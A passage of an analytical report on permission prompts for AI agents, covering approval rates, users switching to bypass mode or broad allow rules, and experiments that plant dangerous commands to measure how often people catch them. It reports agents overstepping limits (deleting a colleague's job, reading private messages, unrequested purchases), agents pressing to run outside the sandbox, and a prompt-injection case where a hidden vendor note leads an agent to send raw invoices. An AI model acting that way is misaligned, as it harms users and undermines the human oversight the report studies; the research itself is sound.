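The dataset offers some support for the high rejection rate for plans. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was presenting a finished plan, though plans account for only 0.1% of tool calls. The dataset contains about 229,000 user messages. If users of every agent interrupted 4.5% of turns, as Claude Code users did, they interrupted about half of all plans. Counting only Claude Code's share of the sessions lowers the estimate to about a third. Both estimates are rough, but Anthropic's 39% falls between them.

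Studies disagree on whether Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with Claude Code asking in only about 3% of turns, and they call the difference surprising. Anthropic also reported higher interruption rates, at about 5% of turns for new users and 9% for experienced ones. The two studies covered different people and months, and they may have counted turns differently. Approval rates could easily be just as sensitive to such choices.

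SWE-chat also has selection problems. It covers early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of its sessions come from Entire's own repository. If a developer abandons a session and keeps none of the agent's work, the session never enters the dataset, so the worst failures are probably underrepresented. A language model classified which messages were objections, and its labels matched human labels 79% of the time.

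Some of the "users" may also be automated. *RealSWE* (2026) found that agents or tools had produced more than half of a filtered set of opening requests from an earlier release of SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues removed data that appeared to come from bots. If some automated messages remain, and people rarely interrupt the turns that follow them, the interruption rate for human users is higher than 4.5%.

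Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a commercial source from outside the agent makers, gives no approval rate. It combines usage data from Claude Code with records of the code that companies produced, and it classes 83% of the very longest turns as having little human supervision. Its data cannot distinguish a person who interrupts the agent from one who gives it more information.

### Browser and desktop agents

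No company appears to have published an approval rate for an agent that operates a browser or a desktop, including OpenAI for ChatGPT's agent mode. Anthropic's 97% covers only Claude Code. According to Anthropic, users of Claude in Chrome's manual mode choose "Allow" or "Deny" for each action, and on certain websites the agent always needs approval for each action. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans, so it is replacing prompts in those apps without having published how people answer them.

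Academic work on web agents has measured how people intervene rather than how often they approve actions. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) records when people take control from an agent, how many steps they carry out themselves, how far into the task they step in and whether they hand control back. These measures are little evidence of approval. A person might take over because typing an address is quicker than explaining it, and a person who leaves the agent alone has not approved any particular action.

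Approval rates for coding agents are a poor substitute for rates for browser agents. A request to pay a named shop a stated price may be easier to judge than a shell command, so people might refuse the wrong requests more reliably. But an agent that asked about every click would produce many needless prompts. Permission for a whole website is also hard to compare with approval of one command, because it can cover hundreds of clicks.

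### Figures from companies that sell the alternative

All three approval rates come from companies that were promoting a replacement for the prompts. Anthropic gave the 93% figure in an account of how it built auto mode, and the 97% figure in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Giri and Raina, engineers on Kiro, published theirs at the launch of "Approve for me", Kiro's automated reviewer. Kiro charges users for the actions it reviews. Anthropic has stopped charging for its reviewer on several plans, but it tells business customers that those who use auto mode deliver about 25% more proposed code changes.

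This commercial interest matters more for how the companies interpret the rates than for whether the rates are correct. Only the companies can count the prompts, and a 97% approval rate does little to make a safeguard they designed look effective. A high rate supports using an automated reviewer if people approve without reading, but supports it much less if nearly all the requests were safe and people knew it. Anthropic favours the view that many people aren't reading, and Giri and Raina warn that constant requests could lead people to miss unsafe actions. Neither company's usage data can distinguish between the two explanations.

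Usage records can show how often an agent interrupts people, how often they refuse and how many have turned the prompts off, but not whether an approved command was safe or whether anyone read it. The companies may already hold more detailed records that would help. If users refused 20% of requests to delete a shared branch of a project and 1% of requests to run tests, for example, their refusals would at least be selective. Rates for individual users would show whether a few people who approve everything account for most of the approvals. Response times would give a minimum figure for careless approval, by showing how many approvals came too quickly for anyone to have read the command.

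## How needless prompts lead users to remove checks

Every permission prompt takes up some of the user's time, and someone who answers dozens a day can save that time by turning them off. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm the prompts prevent. On average, a prompt is worth answering if

p × c × L > t + (1 − p) × f × r

The left side is the expected loss that the check prevents, which is the danger rate p times the catch rate c times the loss L that a dangerous action would cause. The right side is the loss that the check itself causes, because answering takes time worth t and the user wrongly refuses a share f of the safe actions, wasting work worth r each time.

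Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a developer whose time is worth $60 an hour spends ten seconds, or about 17 cents, answering each prompt. Ignoring false rejections, an inattentive reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions is worth paying for only if a dangerous action would cost more than about $1,200. For a selective reviewer who catches 83%, the threshold is about $200. If the inattentive reviewer also refuses 3% of safe actions, and each refusal wastes $2 of work, that reviewer's threshold rises to about $1,700.

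Careful reading probably takes longer than ten seconds. If the selective reviewer needs a full minute, the break-even loss is again about $1,200, about the same as for a quick, inattentive review. For larger losses, the careful review is much better. If a dangerous action would cost $10,000, a minute of careful review gains $7.30 per prompt on average, after subtracting the cost of the time, and ten seconds of inattentive review gains $1.19.

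The agent also sits idle until someone answers. If a prompt goes unseen for five minutes, and the developer values that delay at the same hourly rate, the inattentive reviewer's break-even loss rises to about $38,000. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI complain that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission to fetch google.com.

All these figures depend on p, which users don't know. If one action in a million is dangerous, the $1,200 becomes $1.2 million. Users can only judge from experience, which is mostly reassuring. Someone who has approved 3,000 prompts without seeing any harm, which takes six working weeks at 100 prompts a day, can be about 95% confident that fewer than one approval in 1,000 leads to harm they would notice. Even a careful user would therefore have a growing reason to stop answering prompts, although the inference fails for harm that stays hidden,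 such as a leaked password.

### A few useful prompts among many needless ones

Risk also varies widely between prompts, which the average doesn't show. Suppose that of 1,000 prompts, 990 are for test runs and file listings that carry almost no risk, and ten are for changes to shared systems, one of which is dangerous. The average danger rate is still one in 1,000. Answering only the ten costs $1.67, a hundredth of the roughly $167 it costs to answer them all, and gives the user the same chance of catching the dangerous one. Removing the 990 needless prompts would lower the inattentive reviewer's break-even loss from about $1,200 to about $12.

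A user who could turn off only those 990 prompts would save time at almost no risk, but products rarely offer that choice. Wang and colleagues found that every method in commercial use for reducing approval fatigue either lets the agent do more without asking or relies on a correctly configured sandbox. Some products let a single approval at the start cover a whole session. Bypass mode removes every prompt, including the ten useful ones.

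Sandboxes can also frustrate users into disabling them. Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but demanding to maintain, because users must configure each new capability. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that sandboxes have blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. The agent then offers to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox. The study attributes 41 of its 290 public reports of file misuse partly to sandboxes that were too strict for legitimate work or too permissive about what agents could do inside them. People mostly file such reports after something has gone wrong, so the count doesn't measure how many users disable a sandbox without incident.

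### Why people ignore alarms and security advice

Psychologists described a similar pattern in factories and cockpits long before AI agents. In a 1997 review of how people work with automation, Parasuraman and Riley called the neglect of an automated system "disuse" and named false alarms as a common cause. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the hazard is. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that even a good system's warnings are mostly false, and drivers dislike false warnings.

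Permission prompts are an extreme case, because many agents ask about whole categories of command with little or no estimate of the danger. If one prompted action in 1,000 is dangerous, the other 999 prompts are needless. A developer can also save an allow rule and never see that prompt again, whereas a driver who has learned to ignore collision warnings still hears them.

Ignoring a warning may be reasonable. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who reject security advice are making a sound economic decision. Following the advice takes everyone effort every day, while its benefit can't exceed the harm to the few who would otherwise become victims. His example is an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. That averages 0.98 seconds per user per day, so following any advice that takes longer wastes more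 time than the attack does.

By the same arithmetic, permission prompts can take more time than they save. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day, at ten seconds each, spends about 69 hours a year on them. If an accident with an agent takes ten hours to repair, the prompts have to prevent seven accidents a year to save that much time. If one in 1,000 prompts is for a dangerous action, the developer would see 25 such actions a year and, if inattentive, would stop three or four of them.

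Herley's argument is weaker where accidents vary widely in severity. He was writing about small losses that users could mostly recover, whereas an agent might delete a few files that take minutes to restore or a database that nobody can restore. One very large loss can outweigh years of saved seconds. People who decide from their own experience will tend to overlook such a loss, because most people will never have seen one.

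Prompts also compete for users' attention. In *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011), Böhme and Grossklags argue that attention is scarce, so every unnecessary interaction leaves less of it for everything else that needs it. Whoever adds a prompt doesn't bear the consequences, so software interrupts people too much. One remedy they discuss is a tax on the use of attention, like a tax on pollution. For an agent, the equivalent might be a fixed limit on prompts per session, which would force its designers to choose which actions most need one. Even if each extra prompt has a small effect, the total can be large. Giri and Raina quote an Amazon employee who counted 15 approval requests for basic things, such as listing files, while an agent set up a new workspace.

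Experiments give some support to the idea that users weigh effort against risk. In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) gave 150 online workers a simulated bank account that paid up to $5 in real money. Participants could protect it with two-factor authentication, which required typing in a texted code at each login. The researchers told them how likely a simulated hack was (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much of that risk the codes would remove (50% or 90%). Each evening a script drew random numbers to decide which accounts to empty.

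More than half the participants made the best choice for themselves once the researchers counted the value of their time. They took the protection more often when the risk was higher, and knowing how long it would take also influenced them. Their earlier choices mattered more than either, explaining about 35% of the variation in their decisions, compared with about 15% for knowledge of the time required. Participants in the lowest-risk conditions were far less likely to make the best choice than those in the highest-risk conditions.

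Agent users are in a worse position than these participants, because their risks are probably low and nobody tells them the odds. If they also tend to stay with their first decision, someone who turns prompts off during a busy week may leave them off permanently.

### Losses that fall on someone else

L in the calculation is the whole loss, but the developer using the agent may bear only part of it. Suppose a dangerous action would cost a company $10,000, of which the developer personally bears $500 in lost time and embarrassment. For the company, even inattentive review prevents an average loss of $1.36 per prompt, at a cost of 17 cents. For the developer, the same review prevents an average loss of less than seven cents, so they are better off disabling the prompts.

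Herley found the same split in online banking. Banks absorbed almost all fraud losses, and US rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if they reported the loss within two days. Customers had little reason to work at preventing losses that a bank would refund. When an AI agent causes a loss, there may be no equivalent of the bank to cover it. Anthropic's agent, for example, picked out a computing job by name and tried to delete it, and the job might have belonged to a colleague who had no say in how the agent was set up.

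Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, hated answering permission prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to let them skip permissions altogether. One engineer, Kai Zhou, began building a compromise before Claude Code had one. His prototype sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the 90% that were routine and passed anything sensitive to a person.

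Some developers do act as though they would bear the whole loss. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he goes back to checking each action by hand when an agent works on production systems, because he remains responsible for what happens. This is consistent with the break-even calculation, in which more checking is justified when L is large. But Vorwerck's article is promotional, and its interviewees are satisfied customers, who may be more careful than most.

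### Which checks users have removed

Usage records show that many people have removed at least some checks. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually written an allow rule for shell commands. The company reported 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that cover an interpreter, such as all `python` or `node` commands, which it considers equivalent in practice to the first kind.

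Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly half had given the agent more or less free use of the shell, and hardly anyone who wrote rules wrote only narrow ones. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24% of all users had given it that freedom. Either way, the share of users with allow rules was growing quickly, by about five percentage points every five weeks.

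Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That includes anyone who tried bypass mode once, or whose only click let the agent run one project's tests. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, is a better measure of current behaviour. Some of those sessions may have run inside containers or virtual machines, where Anthropic considers bypass mode appropriate.

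The comparable figure for Kiro is 13.4% of sessions, about half as high. Kiro's users could also approve tools in advance by setting up a custom agent, and the 13.4% would not include those sessions, so the lower figure doesn't show that they are more cautious.

OpenAI has not published rates for Codex, but Trębacz and colleagues looked at how the company's own employees used it. They found that a sizable minority had allowed every command that begins with the word `python`. In Codex, such a rule lets the command run without a prompt and outside the sandbox. They also found a settings file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which lets the agent start a second copy of itself in bypass mode. Since these users worked at a leading AI company, a lack of technical knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

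For an independent count, the cybersecurity company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub projects. Each file lists what the agent may do in one project without asking.

| Command allowed with any input | Share of files | What the rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | 29.0% | Searching for files, but also running any other command on them |
| `rm` | 22.2% | Deleting files permanently |
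| `curl` | 21.3% | Downloading from or uploading to any web address |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Publishing code changes to a shared repository |
| `python` | 14.5% | Running any Python program |
| `node` | 14.4% | Running any JavaScript program |
| `bash` | 2.6% | Running any shell command |

Only 1.1% of the 18,470 files, or about 200, contained a deny rule. Users who had allowed deletion in general had almost never forbidden specific kinds of deletion. It is also hard to judge a rule by its name. Most people know `find` as a search tool, and UpGuard believes many users allowed it without realising that one of its options runs other commands.

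These rules are broad partly because Claude Code suggests broad ones. UpGuard notes that the rules Claude Code offers to save can cover a command with any input. A developer who accepts such a rule may have wanted only to stop seeing one prompt, so the number of people with broad rules overstates how many deliberately chose them.

UpGuard's sample is also unusual because developers normally keep this file out of shared code. The people who published theirs may be less careful than most, or may have been working on hobby projects where little was at stake. UpGuard calls files users, although one person can have many files. At most 31.5% of files contain a `python`, `node` or `bash` rule, and the share is that high only if no file contains more than one of them. That maximum is closer to the lower reading of Anthropic's figures, but Anthropic counted people rather than files, and did so five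 months later.

### Fewer approvals but more interruptions

Users who turn off prompts may still be watching the agent. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, the share of sessions with full automatic approval rose with experience, from about 20% to over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to step in later, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. The company concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and it advises regulators not to require approval of every action.

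This argument has some merit, because a person who watches an agent work can notice that it has misunderstood the task, which nobody could tell from a single command. If the experienced users had simply stopped paying attention, they should have interrupted less often. As Anthropic says, software also suits this kind of supervision because people can test and compare the results before releasing them.

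But the published figures don't show that people watch the sessions in which they have turned approval off, because the interruption rates cover all interactive sessions. Suppose experienced users interrupt 15% of turns when they approve actions by hand and none when they don't. If 40% of their turns are in automatically approved sessions, their overall rate is 9%, which is what Anthropic found. Anthropic attributes the pattern to monitoring, but it could also occur if users had stopped overseeing those sessions.

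A higher interruption rate may not make up for lost prompts either. If a new user sees four prompts in a turn and refuses 3% of prompts, the chance of at least one refusal in that turn is about 11%. Experienced users interrupt only 9% of turns. How much this matters depends on whether Anthropic counted refusals as interruptions, since refusing without a comment normally ends the agent's turn.

Refusing a prompt stops an action before it runs, but someone watching the screen sees a deletion only as it happens or afterwards. Monitoring can stop an agent from spending 20 minutes on the wrong approach, but it is little use against a single command that does its damage in under a second. Most of the common reasons for interrupting concerned the progress of the work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let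 more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

Zhou told Vorwerck that he usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to, and that he once left an agent running from ten in the evening until five in the morning. His sessions had an automated reviewer, but a user who slept while an agent ran in bypass mode would have no check on it until morning.

The comparison between new and experienced users covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before the study appeared, so anyone with 750 sessions had been starting about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning, in which case part of the increase reflects which users stayed rather than a change in their behavior. Anthropic also suggests that some users were only adjusting Claude Code to their taste, since it began by asking about everything, and that experienced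 users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work.

Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing interruption rates separately for sessions with and without manual approval, and by following the same people over time. To find out whether monitoring protects anyone, it would also have to measure how often users stop a harmful action before it finishes.

### Does friction make users remove checks?

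Agent makers agree that needless prompts lead users to remove checks. Trębacz and colleagues make the fullest argument, under the heading "Approval friction harms security". They say frustrated users switch to full access, write rules that are too permissive, or approve commands they don't understand. Giri and Raina describe the same pattern in Kiro, where each prompt made sense on its own but many users turned on bypass mode after enough of them. Gomes and McPeak, writing about the code editor Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, make the narrower claim that people who see too many prompts stop reading them carefully. All of these companies offer an automated reviewer as the solution.

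None of these sources compares users who saw many prompts with similar users who saw few. They offer only a plausible mechanism, some complaints and the fact that many people have turned checks off.

One Kiro user complained that constant approvals kill momentum on long tasks, and another was tired of approving every request. These users were asking Amazon for a better way to handle approvals and presumably still saw the prompts, so their complaints show that the prompts annoyed them but not that the annoyance led them to remove the check.

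Gusto's case shows how easily people can add a causal link when they retell a story. Anthropic's announcement that auto mode would become the default said Gusto had adopted it to end the permission fatigue that was pushing engineers to bypass checks entirely. Anthropic also published a longer article by Vorwerck that day, in which Martin Emde of Gusto had seen permission fatigue slow his team down, and his colleague Kunsman wanted the speed of bypass mode without its risks. The article doesn't say that fatigue had led Gusto's engineers to use bypass mode, though it may have.

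Anthropic has given two explanations for why users remove checks. In February it attributed the gradual increase in automatic approval to users' steadily growing trust. In March it wrote that users escape approval fatigue by using a sandbox or by skipping permissions. Both explanations could be true, but if people remove checks because they have come to trust the agent, cutting needless prompts will not do much to stop them.

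Growing trust might be justified, since people have less reason to check an agent that makes fewer mistakes, however few prompts it shows them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

People also remove checks for reasons other than annoyance or trust. Someone who wants an agent to work overnight can't answer prompts while asleep, and would need some form of automatic approval even if every prompt were useful. Some developers use bypass mode in a disposable container because nothing there is worth protecting. And some users have broad approval rules because the software suggested them.

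The best evidence that users don't simply prefer fewer checks is that people mostly choose to have them before they have had time to tire of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set rules for an agent before it carried out a simulated day of tasks. They could allow each category of action, forbid it or have the agent ask. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 required the agent to ask. For actions involving private data, 23 of 35 people chose to be asked, ten forbade the actions and two allowed them.

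The participants wanted prompts, at least in principle. If Claude Code's users began with similar wishes, something about using the agent must have changed their minds. Friction could explain the change, but growing trust would explain it equally well. The participants were also deciding about an imaginary day, in which asking for a prompt inconvenienced them very little.

Companies could learn more about whether prompts lead people to use bypass mode by studying changes they have already made. Claude Code made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026, while Enterprise customers and those using it through other cloud services kept the old default for a while longer. If prompts do have this effect, the share of sessions in bypass mode should have fallen on the first group of plans relative to the second. The fairest comparison would use people who joined after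 the change, since anyone who had already chosen bypass mode as their default kept it. Even then, a difference could have other causes, because businesses and individuals differ in many ways and auto mode does more for users than reduce prompts.

Kiro's introduction of its own reviewer would be harder to learn from. The feature is off by default, so the users who turn it on are likely to be the ones most annoyed by prompts.

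Researchers could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning developers to two versions of the same agent. One version would ask for approval of every command, including file listings and test runs, and the other only for commands that could do damage outside the project. Both would offer the same allow rules and bypass mode. The researchers would count how many people in each group wrote broad allow rules or turned the prompts off. If 25% of the first group did so, about 150 people per group would be enough to reliably detect a rate of 12.5% in the second group, but detecting a rate of 20% would take about 1,100 per group.

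The experiment would have to last for weeks, because the records suggest that people remove checks gradually. It would also need real stakes, which Redmiles and colleagues created by paying participants money they could lose and assigning the risk at random. Varying both the danger rate and the number of needless prompts would help separate fatigue from trust. If fatigue is the main cause, more needless prompts should lead people to remove checks sooner, even if the agent makes no fewer mistakes. The agent's record should matter more if the main cause is trust.

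Whether friction harms security depends not only on whether it makes people remove checks, but also on how good those checks were. Of 1,000 dangerous actions, an inattentive reviewer already approves 864, so switching to bypass mode lets through only 136 more. For a selective reviewer, the same switch lets through 830 more. In Codex, full access also removes the sandbox, which may do more damage than losing the prompts. An experiment could measure the effect on security directly by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands in both groups and counting how many run, with or without a person's approval.

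It could also test whether the damage is reversible. After some weeks, the researchers could switch everyone to the version with few prompts and see who restores the checks they removed. If people stick with their earlier choices, as the participants with simulated bank accounts tended to, making prompts rarer will help new users much more than those who have already removed checks.

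## Experiments with planted dangerous or unrequested actions

Three experiments from 2026 measured the catch rate by planting bad actions among permission prompts and counting refusals, though one used unrequested actions that weren't always dangerous. Usage records can't provide this rate because they don't label actions as dangerous or safe. The share of planted actions that people refused ranged from 13.6%, when one command interrupted a coding task, to 76%, when people only had to judge redesigned prompts.

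### One dangerous command in a coding session

The lowest of these figures comes from a study for which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

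Each tester saw one planted command, and only 143 testers refused theirs. This design kept one careless person from distorting the result, and the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Some of the 143 who refused may not have noticed the danger. Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused at the same rate, about 32 of them would have refused whatever the command was, which leaves about 11% of testers who refused because of what the command would do.

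The testers were in a borrowed workspace with nothing of their own at risk, so they had less reason to check a deletion carefully than a developer whose laptop holds years of work. They could also reasonably have assumed that whoever built the environment had made it safe, and if they did, approving the command wasn't careless.

The testers also had reason to be more careful than usual, because they knew they were being evaluated and the planted command was obviously dangerous. Paid testers may have hurried to finish, but people at work hurry too. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* often approves requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. The catch rate is also so low that even a large error in it would not change the conclusion. If developers refused dangerous commands three times as often on their own machines, they would still approve 59% of them.

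Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made its reviewer the default. The vendor's role gives some protection against miscounting, but not against a favourable choice of commands. The announcement doesn't list the commands, describe the testers' experience or report how often they refused ordinary prompts. An outside team could repeat the study with published commands. Since the method changes only the text of a prompt, a company could also try it on volunteers working on their own projects, which would answer the objection that nothing was at stake.

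### Does attention fade during a session?

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. If they refused 3% of safe prompts throughout, an early approval lowered the chance that a command was dangerous by about 14%, and a late approval lowered it by 2%.

The announcement doesn't give the number of testers in each group. But if no group had a catch rate above 17%, the overall rate implies that at most 28% of the testers, or about 300 people, were in the group with the 5% rate. Even if that group had only 100 people, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

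Habituation is the obvious explanation, but the late group may also have contained different people. Someone who approves quickly gets through more prompts than someone who reads each one. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and catch 25% of dangerous commands throughout the session, while the rest are quick and catch 5%. Early in the session, the overall catch rate is 17%. If only the quick testers reach 50 prompts, the late catch rate is 5%, even though nobody has become less attentive.

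The late commands don't seem to have been harder to recognise, because the automated reviewer caught about the same share at every stage. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at a random point or compared only testers who went on to see at least 50 prompts. Doing both could separate habituation from differences between people.

An experiment on reviewing finished code gives some support to the idea that attention fades. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with usable results.

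Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Overall, participants were no better at finding hidden defects after a visible failure than before one. Any extra vigilance therefore seems to have worn off after a single success. A coding agent's user might see hundreds of harmless prompts between two dangerous ones.

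Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught a hidden defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where someone missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Time spent on the task was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when people caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners caught 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

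Showing people their mistakes may help them catch more dangerous or unrequested actions. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how their solutions had performed, and the catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Some of the increase could be due to practice, because the study had no comparison group that didn't see the results. Airport screeners get similar feedback on planted threats, and an agent could give it to users after a planted prompt.

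### Unrequested actions on a simulated day

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study by Ting Yan. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

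One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions, taking about eight seconds per prompt. Their overall approval rate was 73%, far below the 97% in Claude Code, so people do refuse often when many requests should be refused. Overreach was so common that it still made up 21% of the actions they approved.

A second group of 35 people wrote standing rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points).

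The rules themselves let few overreach actions run. Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", so most decisions came back to participants as prompts. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and the other 199 produced prompts. Participants approved 133 of those prompts, which accounts for most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

Rule-writers approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among people without rules. Selection explains part of that difference, because the people who objected most strongly could write a "never" rule and see no prompt. But it can't explain why rule-writers had less protection overall, since Yan counted everything that "never" rules blocked as protection. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risks, but the study can't show whether that was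 the reason.

Some participants also went against their own earlier answers. Before the simulated day, they had said how the assistant should handle several similar actions. Rule-writers later received 56 prompts for overreach actions that they had said the assistant should never take on its own, and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or been less firm with a button in front of them.

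Not everyone was assigned to a group at random. Yan extended recruitment to enlarge the rule-writing group, and 19 of its 35 members joined that way. Among the people who were assigned at random, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, so the later recruits did not create it. But the random sample was split unevenly, with only 16 rule-writers, compared with 34 people who approved every action and 44 in a third group. If each group was equally likely, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 600 times. More people may have abandoned the rule-writing version, and those who finished it might not be typical.

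What counts as overreach is also debatable. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would consider helpful. Leaving out that call raises the share of overreach they blocked from 60% to 68%. The other six actions include buying travel insurance for $12. Someone who read that prompt and decided the insurance was a good idea made no mistake, but the study counts the approval as a failure to block. The 59.6% therefore measures how well people held the assistant to its original instructions, and it probably understates how often they refused things they didn't want.

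### Why the results differ so much

The studies differed in how many prompts people saw, how common the bad actions were, what the prompts showed, what kind of harm was involved and what else people were doing. The gap between 13.6% and 59.6% is too large to come from one misleading label.

The number of prompts explains little of the gap between the two groups. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers saw more than 50. But the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had time to tire.

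The frequency of bad actions may matter more. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts for people who judged every action in the simulated day, so they soon had reason to be suspicious. The coding testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Airport studies suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

Yan's third group allows a limited check of this idea. For these 44 people, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten for them to decide, including all seven that were overreach. Bad actions were therefore 70% of what they saw, yet they blocked 53.9% of them, slightly less than the group that saw 39% bad actions. The higher share did not help, even though the assistant had told these participants that it would ask about the actions it was unsure of. This result doesn't show what would happen if the share fell from 39% to one in 50 or one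 in 1,000, which is closer to a real user's situation, and none of the three experiments varied the rate over that range.

The most direct evidence is about differences in the prompt's content. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested four versions of a prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were malicious.

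In one example from the study, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine. A reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the request to the earlier step, when the agent copied the invoices into the file, and to the user's instruction to send only totals.

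| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, with the exact inputs | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

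The last version, which the study calls a Cumulative Consent Ledger, rearranges the facts in the full log without adding any. In the invoice example, it shows a sentence saying that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement over the basic prompt came from supplying the missing information. The estimated further gain from rearranging it was about eight percentage points after adjustment, with a range from 20 points better to four points worse, so it may not be real. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, the ledger did no better than the log, and people approved seven of 30 malicious requests with either one.

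These results suggest that a prompt's content can change the catch rate by about 30 points. Part of the reason is that the two simplest prompts left out the user's restriction, so reviewers couldn't tell that some of the requests broke it. Commercial coding agents usually give reviewers even less help, because the typical prompt Wang and colleagues found shows only a raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found uninformative prompts in 31 of its 290 reports of file misuse.

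Adding the exact inputs raised the catch rate from 45% to 57%, so technical detail isn't necessarily the problem. A command line doesn't explain what the command will affect, while Yan's prompts named the data, recipient or amount involved in ordinary language. Yan's prompts also described familiar harms, and judging a shell command takes more knowledge of computers than deciding whether you want a lounge pass. Professional testers should have had that knowledge, though, and the planted commands were meant to be clearly dangerous.

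Better prompts also take longer to answer. The ledger added about 17 seconds to the median decision, or about 28 minutes a day for someone who answers 100 prompts. Volunteers rated the two most detailed versions as much more demanding than the basic prompt. A user might accept the extra time and effort for a few risky actions, but probably not for every test run.

The remaining difference is what people thought their job was. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, as if supervising a new assistant, and the volunteers who tested the ledger acted as reviewers. The coding testers had software to work on, and prompts interrupted them. People seem to miss a lot when they have another goal. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic work with compromised agents, and only 8.6% noticed the deception.

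In the ledger study, the catch rate was 45% even with the least informative prompt, more than three times that of the coding testers. This suggests that wording accounts for less of the gap than the combination of rare dangers and divided attention, but the two studies involved different people and different harms. A better test would give the same coding testers the same dangerous command, showing some the raw text and others a plain description of its effect. Half of each group would do coding work, and the other half would only review prompts. The researchers could then repeat the test with one, five or ten dangerous commands per session.

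### How much each approval changes the odds

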